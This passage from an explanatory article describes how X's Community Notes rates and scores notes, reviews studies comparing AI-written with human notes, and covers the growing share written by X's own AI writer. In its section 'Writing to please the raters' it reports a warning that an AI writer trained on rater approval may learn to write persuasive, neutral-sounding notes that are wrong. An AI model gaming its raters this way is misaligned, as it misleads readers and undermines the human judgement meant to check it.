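3. Rate. Volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. AI accounts can't rate.
4. Score. X's software turns the ratings into a status: helpful, not helpful or "needs more ratings".
5. Show. Everyone on X sees a helpful note under the post. The status can still change until two weeks after somebody wrote the note, and then it locks.

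A new AI account has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. After that, X limits how many notes it may submit each day and raises the limit if raters like its work.

Any volunteer may rate any note and none has to, so nobody can calculate the quorum from the number of members. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear and about five to be rejected. The ratings must also come from the right mix of people. X tells users that a note appears if "enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful.

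This standard also makes up most of the validity rule. A note may appear only if human ratings have met it, but the rule has no separate test of whether the note is true. The hard part is getting people with opposing views to accept the same correction, which is consensus in the everyday sense. Agreement in the computing sense is easy, because one program calculates a single status for everybody.

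Community Notes hides a note by default, so if too few people rate it, ordinary users never see it. This keeps bad notes off the site, but the misleading post continues to circulate without a note.

A visible note is also provisional until it locks. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that raters approved within about three hours. The account it corrected then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its approved status.

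### How the score rewards agreement between opponents

The scoring model predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which is higher if people tend to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is higher for people who give generous ratings.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, which serves as its helpfulness score.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater's factor and the note's factor. Their product is high when the note suits the rater's point of view.

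The software estimates the factors from who has agreed with whom in the past, without raters reporting their politics. In practice, negative rater factors correspond to left-leaning ratings and positive ones to right-leaning ratings.

Suppose ten people rate each of two notes, and eight of the ten find each note helpful. To keep the arithmetic simple, set the mean and the rater intercepts to zero, let every rater have a factor of +1 or −1, and ignore the penalties the real software adds.

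Ratings of the first note split exactly by side. All eight supporters have a factor of +1 and both opponents have −1. The model fits these ratings perfectly if iₙ + fₙ = 1 and iₙ − fₙ = 0, so the note's intercept and factor are both 0.5. Four out of five people on each side find the second note helpful. The best fit has iₙ + fₙ = 0.8 and iₙ − fₙ = 0.8, which gives an intercept of 0.8 and a factor of 0.

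A majority vote would treat the two notes alike. In this simplified model, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so both sides count equally no matter how many raters each has.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note currently needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must meet some further conditions. The first note passes the intercept test but narrowly fails the factor test, while the second passes both.

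These two thresholds alone would be lenient. A note that pleased everyone on one side and only a tenth of the other would score 0.55 and 0.45 in the simplified model and pass. The real score is stricter because its penalties pull every intercept towards zero, as though each note started with about nine ratings of zero. If r is the average of a note's k ratings after subtracting what the model expects from the raters and their viewpoints, then

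iₙ = r × k / (k + 9).

With ten ratings, the second note's score falls from 0.8 to 0.42, just above the threshold. With five ratings and the same average, it would be 0.29, too low for the note to qualify yet. The penalty on intercepts is also five times the penalty on factors, so when either could explain a note's support, the model attributes most of it to the factor, which doesn't raise the note's score.

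As a side effect, a favourable rating can move a note further from the threshold. Each additional rating raises the total the note needs by 0.40, but a rating of 1 from a generous rater, for whom the model predicts 0.7, adds only 0.3. None of the quorum rules for the release team has this defect.

It makes sense to look for agreement between people who usually disagree, because they are less likely to share a bias. Their votes are closer to independent than those of a panel of similar language models. But the method needs a lot of data. X fits its model to about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and seven colleagues will never produce enough votes to estimate their factors. The release team could apply the principle by hand, for instance by requiring a vote from whichever engineer is usually more cautious.

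### Whether raters prefer AI notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One language model gathered evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. They compared the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning raters favoured the AI notes almost as much, but among right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01. Even so, X showed 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones.

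Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and the score penalizes notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

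*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute think tank, seems to contradict the finding that AI notes have a lower display rate. It covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and finds that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies cover different posts. Human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's writer chose succeeded about twice as often as human notes across the whole site. Posts that many users have flagged probably attract more raters, which helps any note on them. AI writers write only about flagged posts, while people also write about obscure ones. Part of the gap R Street found therefore comes from the choice of posts and doesn't show that the AI notes are better.

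A less favourable analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that, among notes with a verdict, people judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. It also found large differences between bots, which appear in R Street's data too. There, raters judged helpful more than 86% of the notes with a verdict from the seven busiest AI accounts, but only 32% and 46% of those from two smaller accounts. On the same post, raters seem to like a well-built AI writer's notes at least as much as a typical human's, but the ratings depend heavily on who built the AI writer.

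The most common complaint about AI notes is that they aren't needed. R Street found that raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, an AI account correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Raters who reject accurate but out-of-place notes like this one are supplying judgement about context.

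### Who writes the notes now

The AI share has grown so fast that R Street's figures are already out of date. The news site Indicator counted again in May 2026, and Miller and colleagues measured the June share from X's records.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of notes written | Share of notes shown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
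| 1–23 March 2026 | All AI accounts | 12.7% | – | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | – | 50.3% | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | X's own AI writer | 41% | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

The last row covers only the Community Writer, a system that X operates through several accounts. R Street could not tell who ran the AI accounts, and Indicator described their operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta (2026) had reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

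In 2024, before AI began writing notes, 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, according to Indicator. But those people had different blind spots. If the Community Writer misreads a kind of post, half of the visible notes may have the same flaw.

X also now runs both the scoring software and the Community Writer, the account that writes the most notes. Miller and colleagues point out that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as any other AI account, and that its code is open. These are real safeguards, but X could still change the quotas or the scoring rule for everyone.

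So far, AI notes seem mostly to add to human ones. Of the posts with a visible note in June, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes that became visible each day rose 86%.

### Too few ratings

Volunteer raters can't keep up with the notes being written. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes remained at "needs more ratings". R Street blames this mainly on a shortage of raters, but its breakdown of the AI notes suggests that one-sided support is also a cause. Of the AI notes with that status, only 7,040 were waiting just for more ratings. A filter had held back the other 15,500 or so, more than two-thirds, because their support came mostly from one side. Some of those may not have reached raters on the other side yet.

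Other estimates also suggest that both causes matter. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of waiting notes had fewer than ten ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that met every core condition except the intercept threshold. A third of them had good enough ratings that they would pass if they received more like them. But 69% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established contributors after the third day.

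The shortage also causes delay. Among notes that get a verdict, the median wait is about six hours, according to R Street, but a tenth take nearly two days. Laprevotte puts the average time from the original post to the note's appearance at 26 hours, by which point most people who will ever see the post have already seen it.

The Community Writer is designed to use as few ratings as possible. One model predicts which posts could earn a visible note, and others discard weak drafts. After a note is submitted, another model checks its ratings every minute and can withdraw it after as few as three ratings. In June, the Community Writer produced 52% of visible notes with 22% of all ratings, or nearly four times as many visible notes per rating as all other writers combined.

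Closer collaboration can take more human effort. Since February 2026, X has also offered Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to people's suggestions, much as the Habermas Machine revises a group statement after criticism. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions from the first three months. Suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. Yet X showed these notes less often than notes by people or AI alone. Each revision counts as a new note and needs at least five ratings before the software scores it. Collaborative notes also tend to be about posts that attract no other notes, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to them.

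Laprevotte would instead have X publish a note once it has no less support, no more opposition and no fewer raters on either side than each of several notes already published. A favourable rating could then never block a note. Laprevotte replayed 857,256 real notes under this rule. It published 75.4% of the notes that X had shown, plus 35,945 others, which raters liked about as much as the notes that only X's rule had published. When both rules published a note, the new rule did so a median of only 0.9 hours sooner, so it would improve coverage more than speed.

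R Street suggests letting AI rate notes too, with its ratings counting less than people's. AI raters could sort the queue, but they would learn from the same past ratings as the AI writers, so they might approve the notes that people most need to check.

### Writing to please the raters

Before X admitted AI writers, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposed training them on the community's ratings. It also warned that a model rewarded for high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive and sound neutral but are wrong. A related risk is that all notes converge on one bland, inoffensive style.

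The Community Writer now works largely as proposed. Its main model was trained on notes that people had found helpful, and another model predicts whether raters will approve each draft. This makes good use of scarce human judgement but makes that judgement easier to exploit, because the system learns from every rating what raters will accept.

There is little sign of such exploitation yet. In the Columbia Journalism Review's examples, bots wrote as if President Trump were no longer in office, and raters kept those notes off the site. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer cited somewhat more reliable sources than human writers did. Neither finding rules out exploitation, because obvious errors are the easiest to catch and a note may cite a reliable source that doesn't support its claim.

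Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that judged 97% of sampled notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. At that time, people wrote all the notes and nobody had trained a model on the ratings. Highly rated notes tended to be accurate then, but that may change once writers aim directly for high ratings. X could check this by having independent fact-checkers review a random sample of visible AI notes every month.

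### When the two sides won't agree

The rule works worst on the most divisive posts. DiResta describes false claims that officials were rigging the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and fact-checkers quickly covered them. People and AI accounts both proposed notes, but none ever appeared.

R Street's figures show that this was not an isolated case. X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 18.0% of AI notes overall. For human notes, the figures were 5.7% and 8.9%. AI writers do better than people on political posts, perhaps because their wording is more neutral, but their notes on politics are still shown less often than their notes overall.

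The score can't distinguish a dispute over values from one in which one side is wrong about a fact. In both cases the ratings split and the note stays hidden. Lowering the threshold for political posts would let through more corrections that are accurate, but also more that are partisan, and the programme could lose the trust of the people it most needs to reach.

Hiding a note also takes much less coordination than publishing one. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, an organized group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes that others found helpful. The groups of AI agents that Berdoz and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

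X's quotas push AI writers further away from divisive subjects. An account's quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. An established account with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500 notes a day, while one with 5% may submit only 15. If both use their full quota, the first gains a net 100 helpful notes a day and the second fewer than one. An operator who wants to reach many readers therefore has good reason to avoid contested elections. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes a bot built specifically to fact-check political misinformation and expects it to earn a low rating.
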